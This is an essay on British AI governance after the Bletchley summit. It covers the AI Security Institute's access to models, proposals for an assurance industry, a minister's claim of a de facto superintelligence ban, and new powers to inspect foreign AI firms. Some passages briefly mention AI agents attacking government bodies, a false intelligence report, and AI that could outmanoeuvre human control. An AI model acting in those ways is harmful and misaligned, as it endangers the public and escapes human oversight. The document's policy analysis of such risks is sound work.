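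It is hard to say that the United States broke the Bletchley agreement. The governments had accepted responsibility for evaluating models developed in their own countries, and the White House was asking to test American models first. The agreement's weakness was that it set no order of testing and no deadline for sharing. It did move away from leaving companies to judge the safety of their own models, as the UK government said in 2023, but it did not settle which government would judge them instead.

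In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but described its path as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

### A wider role for the institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They want it to support the British "AI assurance" industry, the firms that measure and check whether AI systems are trustworthy. Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, could become the standard tool for public bodies, laboratories and private firms, and so lower the cost of starting an assurance firm. The institute could also help define what the government should require when it buys assurance for critical infrastructure.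 The UK Accreditation Service would then certify the firms that qualified.

They also want it to work with ARIA, the public funding agency that attended the summit, on one or more large research problems. One candidate is how to verify that companies or countries are keeping to limits on AI. Another is a system for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They think Britain could be an "honest broker" on such questions because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

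The economic case for this is weaker than it looks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that an ecosystem has grown up around the institute and the summit, and they credit it with 12,500 jobs and an annual contribution of over £1 billion. Their source is the UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which came out a year after Bletchley. One summit and a new institute are very unlikely to have created most of an industry that size in that time. The three organisations they name as examples, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and Faculty AI, all existed before the summit.

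They also cite a forecast that the world market will reach $276 billion by 2030. It comes from a memo by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways. *Assuring Growth* urges the British government to help build up this industry. Because they were arguing for public support, they had a reason to prefer a high forecast, though this one may turn out to be right.

A harder problem with the proposal is that assurance firms also need access to models, and an American developer that keeps a model from a government institute is very unlikely to give it to a start-up in London. An institute that the White House can cut off with a request would also struggle to be an honest broker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the technical staff could be overstretched, and reply that doing fewer tests before release would free some of them. But those tests produced the first achievement they list. Their plan makes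 sense as insurance against losing access to models, but it does little to justify giving up the fight for that access.

### The minister's ban on superintelligence

The alternative is a law, and British ministers had trouble deciding whether they wanted one. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), a news article, covered their hesitation on 7 October, while the institute's access was still in doubt. Breese is a reporting fellow at Tech Policy Press and openDemocracy.

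Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to follow it with a global code. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. He said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

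John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. On this account, developers face large licensing costs and a risk of lawsuits rather than the ban Narayan described.

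Even that risk is uncertain. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, knew of no leading British case on training AI with copyrighted material. The closest was Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. The High Court rejected a further claim because the model did not store copies of the pictures. The case also shows a gap in Narayan's argument, because a copyright rule that covers training in Britain does not cover a model that a company trains in California and sells to British customers.

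Narayan's point about infrastructure is no stronger, because the government is trying to remove the obstacle, limited data centre capacity. He put British capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and wanted much more by 2030. Breese found that Narayan's own department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and that forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3. It is unclear when the supposed ban would end, because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need. Buyers said that apart from rules for particular sectors and general emergency powers, Britain has "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

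Breese describes legislators as caught between "preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm". Her example of future catastrophe is the warning by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Her examples of present harm are a false intelligence report that could have led to military escalation, and damage to mental health. This tension clearly resembles the 2023 dispute over the summit's agenda, though calling it a continuation of that dispute is an inference.

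In 2023 the present harms that campaigners had in mind came mostly from simple systems that rank job applicants or score borrowers, whereas the attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada that Breese mentions came from agents built by frontier companies. Present harm and frontier risk now overlap, which makes a law that addresses both easier to imagine. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Breese that only those who develop and deploy agents can be responsible for what agents do. A clear rule on liability would help the victim of a hack today and give companies a reason to prevent a worse one.

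Within weeks, the government put a more definite proposal to Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported on 24 October that the government had tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British protection against AI risks, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of safety evidence before release.

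Participants had raised both ideas at Bletchley. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and some suggested that developers should in certain cases have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The chair's summary left both ideas for later summits. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have the legal power its institute has lacked since 2023, but will have to apply that power to companies whose own government may be telling them to wait.
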